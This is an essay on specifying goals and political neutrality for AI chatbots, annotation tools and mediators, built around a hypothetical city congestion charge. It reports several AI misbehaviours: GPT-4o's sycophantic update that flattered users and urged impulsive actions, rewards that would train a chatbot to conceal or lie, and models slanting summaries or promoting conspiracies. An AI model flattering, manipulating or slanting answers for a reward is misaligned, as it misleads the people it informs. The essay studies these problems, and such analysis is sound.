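# Specifying neutral and sincere goals for AI systems that aim to improve public discourse

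## Why an AI system that improves discourse needs a carefully specified goal

Public discourse is the open argument through which people form and change their views on shared questions, in council meetings and newspapers, on social media, and now often in conversation with an AI model. Researchers and companies are building three broad kinds of AI systems meant to improve that argument. Chatbots answer people's political questions, one person at a time. Annotation and ranking tools work on people's posts, adding context to misleading ones or ordering them in a feed. Mediators use a divided group's opinions to draft statements that all its members might accept.

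All three exist in some form. On the social network X, Community Notes lets users add context to one another's posts. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* sketches an extension of this idea to the whole internet, along with a tool that would flag persuasive but misleading sentences. One well-documented mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes as follows. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion, and a language model generates a batch of candidate group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The group then criticizes the winning statement in writing, and the cycle repeats.

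The behaviour of a trained AI system depends heavily on what its training rewarded, not just on instructions such as "improve public discourse". OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), describes starting with a pre-trained model and fine-tuning it on examples of ideal responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that its outputs earn a higher score, called the reward. Specifying a goal for a trained system therefore means choosing the examples, the score and the tests that a new version must pass. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer cares about. For example, the Habermas Machine is supposed to find common ground, and it uses a set of predicted rankings as its proxy.

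A proxy for a goal tends to become unreliable once a system is optimised for it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-up is some evidence that an answer was good, but stronger evidence that it was pleasant. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the primary reward signal.

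### A city and its congestion charge

Suppose a city council proposes a daily fee for driving into the centre on weekdays. Supporters expect shorter bus journeys, cleaner air and money for public transport. Opponents point out that a low-paid shift worker with no night bus would pay several hundred a year, that traffic would spill into the streets just outside the zone, and that some shops would lose customers. Suppose also that all six points are true, and that residents disagree only about how much each one matters.

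The council uses three AI systems. A chatbot on its website answers residents' questions about the plan. A notes tool adds context to posts about the charge on a local social network and determines which notes appear first. A mediator collects opinions from a panel of residents and drafts a joint statement for the councillors. The engineers need a goal for training all three, and they quickly think of five candidates.

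### Five goals that fail

Engagement is the easiest goal to measure, because the clicks, replies and minutes are already in the logs. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes that most social media feeds largely choose items that a model predicts will draw views, clicks and watch time. In the experiment reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), people with more extreme views engaged more actively. A ranking that rewarded engagement therefore moved extreme content up to where less extreme users saw it, and they began to interact with it too. The setting was artificial and people may behave differently on a real platform, but the mechanism requires only that people with more extreme views click more than others. Engagement also doesn't track what users say they want. When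 participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) set up feeds based on values they chose themselves, the order of items was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement-ranked feeds.

Engagement does not have to conflict with good discourse. Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Pooled, their five alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, a small effect. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. Because similar interventions moved engagement in both directions, a council that measured only active time would learn very little about whether the argument over its charge had improved.

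Political discussion can become more civil while people move further apart, so civility alone is an incomplete goal, even though insults make most arguments worse and automatic classifiers can count them. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) compared millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Average toxicity fell by enough to move a median comment to roughly the bottom fifth of the range. Over the same period, liberal authors posted more liberal comments and conservative authors more conservative ones, a shift large enough to move a median author into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Wang and colleagues attribute the shift to comments probably written with AI help, which tended to echo the stance of the post they answered.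 They had to infer AI help from features of the text, and a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude every other cause, though their checks gave evidence against the 2022 midterm elections as an explanation.

Greater distance between the sides is not bad in itself, since people may have become clearer about what they think. Echoing is a problem because people who echo a post have not answered it. In the city, a thread where supporters of the charge politely congratulate one another would get a perfect civility score. A tool trained on that score would learn to bury the shift worker's furious post about the missing night bus, which would score terribly. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which favours AI-supported deliberation, calls for moderation that keeps people civil without suppressing substantive disagreement. A toxicity score does not measure whether such disagreement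 has been suppressed.

Agreement is the natural target for the mediator, but there are at least two ways to get it without improving the discussion. The first is to write statements with little content. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements, although the Habermas Machine's statements were informative in the groups of up to five people who tested it. "Residents want a city that is easy to get around" might win the approval of the entire panel, but it would be useless to councillors who have to vote for or against a fee. The second is to persuade the residents to endorse a statement as it stands. Enríquez and colleagues object that a consensus manufactured through persuasion lacks the civic learning that makes agreement worth having, and a score that only counts endorsements doesn't measure that learning.

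That worry about persuasion leads some people to the opposite goal, that the system should leave beliefs unchanged. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues from early 2024, in which conversations with several chatbots moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, even though nobody had told the chatbots to persuade anyone. An engineer could respond by measuring a resident's support for the charge before a conversation (b₀) and after it (b₁), and training the chatbot to minimise the penalty (b₁ − b₀)².

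Suppose a resident opposes the charge because she thinks it applies on Sundays, and she asks the chatbot whether it does. A plain "no" raises her support from 30 to 45 out of 100, at a penalty of 225. A vague reply leaves her at 30 and incurs no penalty, so training favours the vague reply. If she is likely to find the right answer elsewhere, a reply that discredits that answer in advance may get the lowest penalty. Stray objects that such training makes no distinction between good and bad reasons for changing one's mind, and so produces a machine that argues, conceals or lies to keep people's opinions the same. Stray points to the same flaw in robotics, where a penalty on any change in a robot's surroundings gives the robot a reason to stop everyone else from changing things. Relaxing the rule so that only the average shift across all residents must be zero does not solve the problem. If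 the Sunday mistake is common among opponents, the chatbot can correct it without penalty only if it lowers other residents' support by the same total amount.

Stray argues that AI systems could still mislead people under the last and most respectable candidate goal, which is to say only true things and let people draw their own conclusions. They could do so by leaving out facts, picking convenient examples or framing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) counts emphasizing a policy's drawbacks while ignoring its benefits as a form of bias, and an opponent of the policy could do this without saying anything false.

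Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured how readily language models slant a summary towards an objective. They wrote 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it, and had 12 model configurations summarise the facts under two instructions. One instruction was neutral. The other gave the model an institutional role and an objective, such as raising enrolment, without saying how to pursue it. The summaries covered 99.6% of the adverse facts under the neutral instruction and 98.5% under the objective. But under the objective, favourable facts appeared earlier, significantly so in 11 of the 12 configurations, and in all 12 the wording tilted towards the objective, as "just $8,900" tilts "$8,900". The benchmark scores the texts, not their effect on readers, and another language model did the scoring. Still, a checker that looked only for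 false statements or missing facts would have passed almost all of these summaries. A council chatbot told to build support for the charge could likewise include all six points but put the buses first and the shift worker last.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the model argued for the theory with permission to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. When its instructions required accurate and truthful arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points. The rule helped a great deal, partly because the model did not argue for the theory at all in about 15% of those conversations. About 6% of the model's checkable claims were still plainly false under the rule. But even the most accurate quarter of the conversations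 raised belief by about five points, although nearly all the theories were false.

Misleading truths can also do more total damage than lies, because many more people see them. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on research into Facebook links about COVID vaccines, says that vaccine-sceptical stories fact-checkers had not flagged lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged stories. One of the unflagged stories was about a rare case of a healthy young person who died after a vaccination. If the city's notes tool checked only for falsehood, it would have nothing to add to a true but misleading post about a florist who closed after a similar charge began in another town.

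### What a usable goal has to settle

The failures have different causes, but together they show that a goal must define improvement more directly than scores for engagement, civility or agreement do. All three scores can rise while residents understand the charge, and one another, no better than before.

It also needs a rule of neutrality between positions. The six points are all true, but the chatbot still has to choose which to include and in what order, and an instruction to be truthful doesn't settle those choices. The rule must not assume that the charge is a good or bad idea. Stray's candidate is maximum equal approval, which means choosing the answer that both sides accept as a fair account of their view at equal rates, with that rate as high as possible.

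The choice of goal also affects whose input counts. Ranking by engagement gives the most influence to whoever clicks most, and Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, warn that small groups of extreme users can come to dominate a system optimised for it. Agreement depends on who takes part, and a panel made up only of cyclists would quickly agree on the congestion charge. Bridging, which ranks contributions by the approval they win from people who usually disagree, can be skewed if the people giving approval are not who they appear to be. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input. A motorists' campaign could tell its members to mark down every compromise, and anyone with a few hundred fake accounts could do the same.

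Finally, the goal has to specify which kinds of influence are allowed. A goal of keeping people's beliefs fixed would forbid all influence, even good arguments, while a goal that only counts how many people agree would permit any kind. The line has to fall somewhere between giving people reasons they can weigh and manipulating them, which roughly means bypassing their reasoning.

A system can fail at any one of these parts while satisfying the others. A chatbot that plays equally on the fears of supporters and opponents is even-handed but manipulative. A mediator can treat all its participants fairly even if half of them are fake. And a system could satisfy every rule about sides, participants and influence by producing text so cautious that nobody learns anything from it.

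### Judging the route or the destination

Suppose that support for the charge among residents who used the chatbot rises from 48% to 53%. We could judge this change by its outcome, meaning the opinions residents ended up with, or by the process that produced them. The five-point rise alone is not enough to judge the process. Stray judges the shift towards Biden by its process, saying it might be legitimate if it came from better arguments, and unacceptable if the chatbots had left out key information or perspectives.

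The two standards can conflict in either direction. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) separates outcome harms, which follow from the result of persuasion, from process harms, which come from its manipulative elements. In its example of an outcome harm without a process harm, an AI system uses good reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person then develops an eating disorder. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a process harm even when it changes no one's mind. A chatbot that frightens a resident into backing the charge has wronged him even if the charge later benefits him.

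The outcome standard is also circular on a contested question. To grade residents by whether they ended up on the right side, the council would already have to know whether the charge is a good idea, which is what the city is arguing about. This problem does not arise for facts that anyone can look up, so the council can test whether people who used the chatbot know the hours and the price.

Applying the process standard takes more work than measuring a shift in opinion, because somebody has to examine the conversations, whereas a two-question survey can detect a shift. A steady drift towards one side is at least a reason to examine the conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers both process and outcomes, using changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. If manipulative techniques in a model's text turn out to predict those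 changes, developers could screen for the techniques before release.

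## Which questions a system should be neutral about

Even if we judge a system by its process, we still have to decide what it may take for granted. If a resident asks the city's chatbot whether the charge will cut traffic, the chatbot could answer the question or describe the two sides of the argument. Someone may complain about either reply. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what was supposed to be neutral, and on whether the chatbot should be neutral on this question at all.

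### Aims, effects and reasons

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. A system can favour a viewpoint in its aim, its effects or its reasons. It is neutral in its aim if nobody built it to help one side. It is neutral in its effects if using it leaves neither side better placed than before. It is neutral in its reasons, which philosophers call neutrality of justification, if the case for each design choice doesn't depend on one side being right.

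Suppose the engineers give the chatbot accurate data from cities with similar charges, and the data show that traffic in the centre usually falls. They do this because residents keep asking for it, not to help either side. Support for the charge then rises, because some opponents had expected no fall. The chatbot is neutral in its aim and reasons but not in its effects. Forcing the effects to be neutral would have the same problem as keeping beliefs fixed. The aim would also no longer be neutral, because the engineers would be choosing each answer according to which side it helped.

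A choice can also have a neutral justification without a neutral aim, or the reverse. An engineer who privately wants the charge to pass might put the traffic figures first because they help its case, and defend the choice on grounds that any opponent would accept, such as the number of residents who ask about traffic. Another engineer, with no opinion on the charge, might report its cost only as an average per household because the finance department does it that way, which hides what the shift worker would pay. Nobody intended this, but the choice makes sense only to someone who thinks the total cost matters more than who pays it, and residents disagree about that.

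Fisher and colleagues point out that effects are hard to evaluate because outcomes are uncertain, and that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent. Intent is a little easier to discern in a trained system because the developer can publish the instructions and the reward, although training may also produce tendencies that nobody wrote down. Reasons are easier for both sides to examine than effects or intent, so they are the best basis for a goal.

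The relevant kind of neutrality for a system that informs people is epistemic neutrality, which means judging how beliefs are formed and supported without assuming in advance which contested position is correct. An epistemically neutral chatbot can report the traffic data, because an opponent of the charge can check how the researchers counted the cars, but it can't start by assuming that the charge is a good idea. What this definition requires depends largely on which questions count as contested, and somebody has to decide that.

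### When a question is open

Teachers also have to decide which questions to be neutral about. They can teach an answer as settled, with the aim that pupils accept it, or teach the question as open, presenting rival answers without steering pupils towards any of them. Philosophers of education disagree about which questions should be taught as open and have proposed three main criteria.

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open when people disagree about it. The criterion is appealing largely because researchers can check this with a survey. The British philosopher Robert Dearden objected in 1981 that anyone could then make any question open by denying the accepted answer, even out of ignorance or self-interest.

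Dearden preferred an epistemic criterion, which Michael Hand defended at length in a 2008 article. By this criterion, a question is open when contrary answers are each rationally defensible, meaning that a person could hold either without going against the evidence or the arguments. Hand holds that the purpose of education is largely to equip pupils to think and act rationally, so a teacher who presents an answered question as open is inviting them to ignore decisive reasons. He applies the criterion to morality as well as science, and has argued that schools should teach that gay relationships are morally acceptable, even though many people disagree.

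Under the political criterion, a moral question is open when the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic liberties and equal citizenship, don't settle it. The rationale is that a state should not use its schools to promote answers that go beyond the values its citizens can be expected to share. Hand objects that teachers could then have to treat a moral question as unresolved even though it has a well-justified answer, because those values do not entail that answer. Still, the criterion has some force for a council's chatbot, which is much more like a state school than a newspaper's chatbot would be, because its statements carry public authority and opponents of the charge help pay for it.

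Now consider the question "does the charge cut traffic?" Suppose that eleven of twelve comparable cities recorded a clear fall inside the zone, that the twelfth had a badly enforced scheme, and that 40% of residents still expect no fall. The question is open by the behavioural criterion but settled by the epistemic one, at least for traffic inside the zone. The political criterion was made for moral questions and doesn't work here. Liberty and equality entail nothing about vehicle counts, so the criterion, read literally, would make every empirical question open. Only the epistemic criterion lets the chatbot say "yes, inside the zone, very probably". It also limits the answer to that claim, since the effect on traffic just outside the zone, or in the centre ten years later, may be open by any standard.

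"Is the charge fair?" is an open question under all three. Residents disagree about it. One person can reasonably think that drivers who cause congestion should pay for it, and another that a flat fee falls too heavily on people with low wages and no night bus. Public values rule out some schemes, such as one that charged members of one religion double, but they don't settle whether the fee should be flat or discounted. The question still includes some closed questions, such as how many low-paid workers drive into the centre and what they would pay in a year. The chatbot should answer those plainly and let the resident judge whether the charge is fair.

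The choice of criterion matters most for factual questions that have become political, and the epistemic criterion is clearly better for these. Its weakness is that someone has to judge what is rationally defensible. The American education researcher Diana Hess has described questions that "tip" from open to settled or back again. While a question is tipping, people disagree about whether it is open or settled, and a rule that refers to reasonable views won't resolve that disagreement. Fisher and colleagues note that the philosopher John Rawls, whose work inspired one of their proposals, deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague.

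### False balance, and who decides what is settled

False balance means presenting two answers as equals when the evidence strongly favours one of them. A chatbot that devoted one paragraph to the eleven cities and one to the twelfth could easily lead a resident to conclude that transport researchers were evenly split, even if everything it said was true. Fisher and colleagues, who call the problem "both-sidesism", add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so treating them equally can let in worse information. False balance can also occur on moral questions. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model since replaced, about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it responded with a range of perspectives 68.8% of the time.

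Developers who worry about false balance can overcorrect and treat a question as settled too early, perhaps based on one study from one city. This error is harder for a team to catch if its members already agree.

The usual remedy is to give each view space in proportion to its weight, which requires a way to weigh views. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to allocate attention according to views' "level of acceptance and evidential support". In the city, the view that traffic won't fall has 40% acceptance but almost no evidential support, and the rule did not rank one measure above the other.

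Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires editors to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. A view's popularity among the public or among editors doesn't count, so a belief with many followers but no serious published support may get no space in the main article on a subject. Editors should attribute opinions to the people who hold them and should not present seriously contested claims as facts. They also should not present facts as mere opinions, which is the mistake an overcautious chatbot is more likely to make. The policy in effect applies a behavioural criterion to a selected population, using disagreement among reliable publications as a proxy for reasonable disagreement. Editors must then argue about which publications are reliable, but this is some progress because they argue on public pages,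 where anyone can read the outcome.

The council is badly placed to decide what is settled about its own charge. The chatbot's developer knows little about the city, and transport researchers know about traffic but have no special authority on fairness. Researchers acceptable to both sides could write a short list of settled facts, publish it with the evidence and a date, and let residents challenge any entry. The list could still be wrong, but an opponent could find the error and point to it, which is nearly impossible when the judgement exists only inside a trained model.

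### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue on both theoretical and technical grounds that no system can be fully neutral. The ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate position is also a position. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Their remarks on intent and outcomes also imply that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral. On the technical side, training data and human ratings carry biases, and a model whose outputs vary at random may be neutral on average but slanted in a given conversation.

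If the chatbot refuses to discuss the charge, its silence probably helps whoever is currently winning, so the point about inaction counts against full neutrality of effects. It doesn't show that the refusal had a partisan aim. The point about the moderate position is a good objection to a chatbot that recommends a half-price charge as a compromise, but a chatbot can explain the dispute without recommending anything. Success is hard to verify, but that doesn't make it impossible. The point about tolerance seems right to me as far as it goes, and Fisher and colleagues allow that neutrality of justification may be achievable for people who accept such values as its basis.

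The more general reply is that neutrality comes in degrees, even if complete neutrality is impossible. Fisher and colleagues take this point from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Similarly, some maps are much more accurate than others, though none is perfect. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight approximations of neutrality, which would look roughly like this in the city.

| Approximation | What the city's chatbot would do | Main cost |
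|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to discuss the charge | Residents learn nothing |
| Avoidance | Give the hours and price when asked if the charge is fair | Frustrating, and a bare fact may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Set out every reasonable view | Long answers, false balance, disputes over "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | Take a side and label the answer as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
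| Uniform neutrality | Give cyclists and motorists the same answer | No tailoring to the person |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirror each resident's own leaning | Reinforces what people already think |
| System transparency | Publish the chatbot's known leanings | Reveals bias without removing it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Leave residents to choose among chatbots with different leanings | Contradictory answers and too much to read |

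Fisher and colleagues rate the eight approaches on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and none does well on all five. Raz's point about degrees therefore helps a designer only when one system is plainly closer to neutral than another. Refusal and pluralism, for example, both rate well on fairness but differ in almost everything else. Uniform and reflective neutrality are close to opposites. Uniform neutrality requires M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning the model M gives about the same answer to question x whether the information about the user is K or L. Reflective neutrality requires the answer to change with the user. A city trying to improve debate among its residents has good reason to prefer uniform neutrality, because a chatbot that agreed with everybody would favour no side but would leave each resident with a worse understanding of the other side.

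### Does it matter who is speaking?

People who accept epistemic neutrality can still disagree about whether a speaker's identity is part of the support for a claim. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) contrasts two standards. Under the "Platonic" standard, a system assesses arguments only on their form and evidence and treats the source as a distraction. This presupposes a privileged standpoint from which somebody can certify correct reasoning. The "Liberal" standard, which is unrelated to party politics, is based on the view that nobody has such a standpoint. It sets procedures for inquiry and allows the system to consider the source if it does so openly and by the same logic for every side.

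Current models react to sources, but not in a principled way. In a preregistered study that Loi summarises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average score of 0.64 out of 1 when the text was attributed to College Republicans, and 0.36 when the same text was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. A civil-rights argument attributed to the same two groups scored 0.72 and 0.74 respectively. A fixed preference for Republicans would have shifted the scores for both texts equally. Loi tentatively suggests that the model scored the national-security argument lower because it judged CODEPINK an unlikely source for it. In an earlier, exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed ignoring the source in one conversation and stressed the importance of considering it in another.

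Deleting all the names would stop this, and Loi agrees that names are irrelevant where anyone can inspect the proof or the data. That applies to the vehicle counts from the twelve cities if the researchers publish them. But most claims in a public argument are testimony. If the traders' association says that its members expect to lose a tenth of their sales, residents can't check the books, so they have good reason to want to know who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain. If a motorists' club concedes that the charge will cut traffic, the concession may deserve extra weight because it goes against the club's interests. Loi says this holds only if the club really made the concession and it really harms the club's interests in a way that is relevant to whether the club is reliable.

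Loi tests a norm by asking whether people who want inquiry to remain cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject it. The norms that pass include representing disagreements fairly and keeping judgements stable when only the framing changes. A system should also separately judge the quality of an argument, the credibility of its source and the likelihood that the source really made it.

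A defender of the Platonic standard could respond by writing rules for sources too, such as a fixed bonus for any concession against interest. Loi answers that breaking ranks has worse consequences for some groups than for others, so the list of rules would never end. That is probably true, but the alternative is discretion, and Loi accepts that two systems following the same Liberal norms might reach different judgements. An auditor checking whether the chatbot treats cyclists and motorists alike would much prefer fixed rules. Discretion also depends on the system's assumptions about what each group will say, which could be stereotypes. Loi wants those assumptions to rest on documented commitments and track records.

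The standards differ less in practice than their names imply. For mixed cases, Loi recommends ignoring the source when assessing whatever people can inspect and considering it when assessing the rest. The council could adopt this approach without first deciding what reason is.

### Rules that institutions have written

An executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order applies only to federal purchasing. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, an exception that resembles output transparency. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance directing agencies to put these requirements into contracts, obtain documentation from vendors,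 and update their purchasing procedures by March 2026.

The order's general rule favours no side, but its main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which one American party largely supports and the other largely opposes. The order's justification is therefore not neutral in the sense used above. Supporters can answer that the order corrects an existing tilt, and Fisher and colleagues report that most current models lean liberal. A correction aimed at one side may be warranted, but only if measurements of the tilt support it, and a vendor would need to know when the correction was complete.

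Anthropic relies more on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the company's intentions for its model Claude, Askell and Carlsmith generally favour good values over strict rules, though they grant that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. They write that by default Claude should not volunteer opinions on hot-button political issues, much as a civil servant dealing with the public would not. This professional reticence is meant for questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and it does not excuse false balance where the evidence is clear. The approach is close to Hand's criterion, and it would let Claude answer the traffic question without saying whether the charge is fair.

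OpenAI's October 2025 text was more explicit and combined the criteria. On factual questions, the assistant was to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, which is an epistemic test. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it was generally to give context without taking a stance, but it was to say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. That exception seems to apply the political criterion. The text also warned against false neutrality on questions with no valid opposing view, and treated refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda in itself, on the grounds that silence endorses the status quo.

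The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Objectivity remains a strong default, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like, which rules out reflective neutrality as a default. According to the same report, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new text.

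The permission for developers matters a great deal to the city, because a council that builds its chatbot on someone else's model is a developer. In an example from the 2025 text, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies, although the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI's rules at the time barred third parties from slanting answers this way where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself, but generally gave developers wide latitude in their own products. The council could therefore tell its chatbot to argue for the charge, and residents might never find out. Because it cannot rely on its supplier for neutrality, the council has to write the requirement into its own goal and publish the instructions it gives the chatbot.

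## Neutrality as equal approval from opposing sides

A requirement of neutrality helps the council only if its engineers can tell which of two answers is more neutral. Under maximum equal approval, the rule Stray proposed, the people who disagree make that judgement. Each side only has to accept the answer as a reply to a question on which people differ, and doesn't have to like the other side's position. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a formula and tested it on 7,434 people in the United States.

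### From a survey to an answer

The first step is to define the sides with a canonical question, a survey question that captures the main disagreement. In the city, it could be "Do you support or oppose a daily charge for driving into the centre?" Each resident's answer determines their side, so a conservative who supports the charge counts as a supporter.

The council then collects several answers to one prompt, such as "is the charge fair?", and has people on both sides rate each answer. For a prompt x and an answer y, s₁(x, y) is the supporters' approval and s₂(x, y) is the opponents', both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each score can be the share of people on that side who approve or their average rating, with "strongly disagree" worth 0, "neither" 0.5 and "strongly agree" 1. Suppose three answers score as follows.

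| Answer | Supporters (s₁) | Opponents (s₂) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the charge | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| B: gives a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| C: gives the price and adds that opinions differ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Answer C is perfectly equal, and an engineer who looked only at the gap would choose it. But supporters and opponents both prefer B. Before comparing gaps, the council therefore has to discard every answer that it could replace with a better one for one side at no cost to the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, P(x). C drops out because of B. A stays, because no other answer pleases supporters as much. B has the smaller gap of the two that remain, so it wins:

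y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over all y in P(x)

Instead of the gap, the engineers could measure balance by the ratio of the two scores, or choose the answer whose lower score is highest, which also selects B. These methods sometimes select different answers. If the frontier consisted of (0.80, 0.62) and (0.60, 0.63), minimizing the gap would select the second answer, although its score is 20 points lower among supporters and only one point higher among opponents. Maximizing the lower score would select the first, which seems more sensible.

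The three measures agree if there are enough answers to choose from. Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be nearly continuous, because small changes of wording can shift approval slightly either way. If it is continuous, and runs from answers that supporters prefer to answers that opponents prefer, it must cross the line s₁ = s₂. It can cross only once, because one of any two points on that line is better for both sides, which means the other is not on the frontier. All three measures select the crossing point, though there may be more than one answer there, since several texts could earn the same two scores.

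The two sides' approval ratings never cross if one side dislikes every answer. Suppose opponents distrust the council so much that they rate a balanced answer 0.45 and a one-sided case against the charge only 0.50, while supporters rate them 0.70 and 0.55. If those are the only candidates, the rule selects the one-sided case because the gap between the two sides' ratings is smaller. Opponents' distrust of the council would then have biased the answer in their favour.

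### What Americans approved of

The study covered 20 American policy disputes that depend mainly on values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each dispute, the researchers took ten prompts from Reddit, nearly all lightly edited posts, ranging from neutral questions to strongly charged ones on either side. They generated eight answers of about 150 words to each of the 200 prompts, 1,600 in total. Five of the eight were default answers from different models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three. It argued each side's case in a separate answer, then condensed the two cases into a balanced answer that gave them equal space and ended with a paragraph that took no side.

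Participants stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated every answer on seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response" and "I can trust this AI". The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval across the 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Equal-approval choice |
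|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% of issues | 60% of issues |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Conservative case (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| Liberal case (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

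The balanced answer did well with both sides, although one side could have distrusted AI more or found the paragraph on its own view weak. Switching to the ratio or the lower score left its 60% unchanged. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. These scores are average ratings, not percentages of people who approved, and 0.68 is slightly below "agree".

Grok's default is a real example of answer C. It was almost even on average, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer was better for one side and no worse for the other. Its evenness was also partly an effect of averaging, which can give a model no overall lean even if it is slanted on most of the questions people ask. Grok did better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation.

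The other four defaults leaned liberal overall, although most defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and hate speech. Such findings depend on the model version, the country and the measure. *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter article on models released by late summer 2025, reports that earlier tests rated Grok the most left-wing. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a Swedish study in which only Grok clearly departed from the centre. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* tested newer models and found at least some leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's.

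On average, partisans rated their own side's case about 0.75 and the balanced answer around 0.06 lower, a drop of less than 10%. A small drop matters for any chatbot that competes with others, because partisan users can switch to one whose answers favor their side. The drop was larger on some issues: conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services.

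Charged prompts lowered approval, particularly of the default answers, possibly because models follow the slant of the question. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief. But participants in the PARETO study were rating replies to somebody else's question, which appeared above the answer, and some may have rated the reply lower because they disliked the question.

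### Why equal approval might count as neutrality

Stray and colleagues argue for including both sides by citing John Stuart Mill, who thought people should confront opposing views in their most plausible and persuasive form. For weighting the sides equally, they cite Jürgen Habermas's ideal of political participation on an equal footing and Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own position in society. A resident who didn't know whether she would support the charge could not tailor the rule to suit herself.

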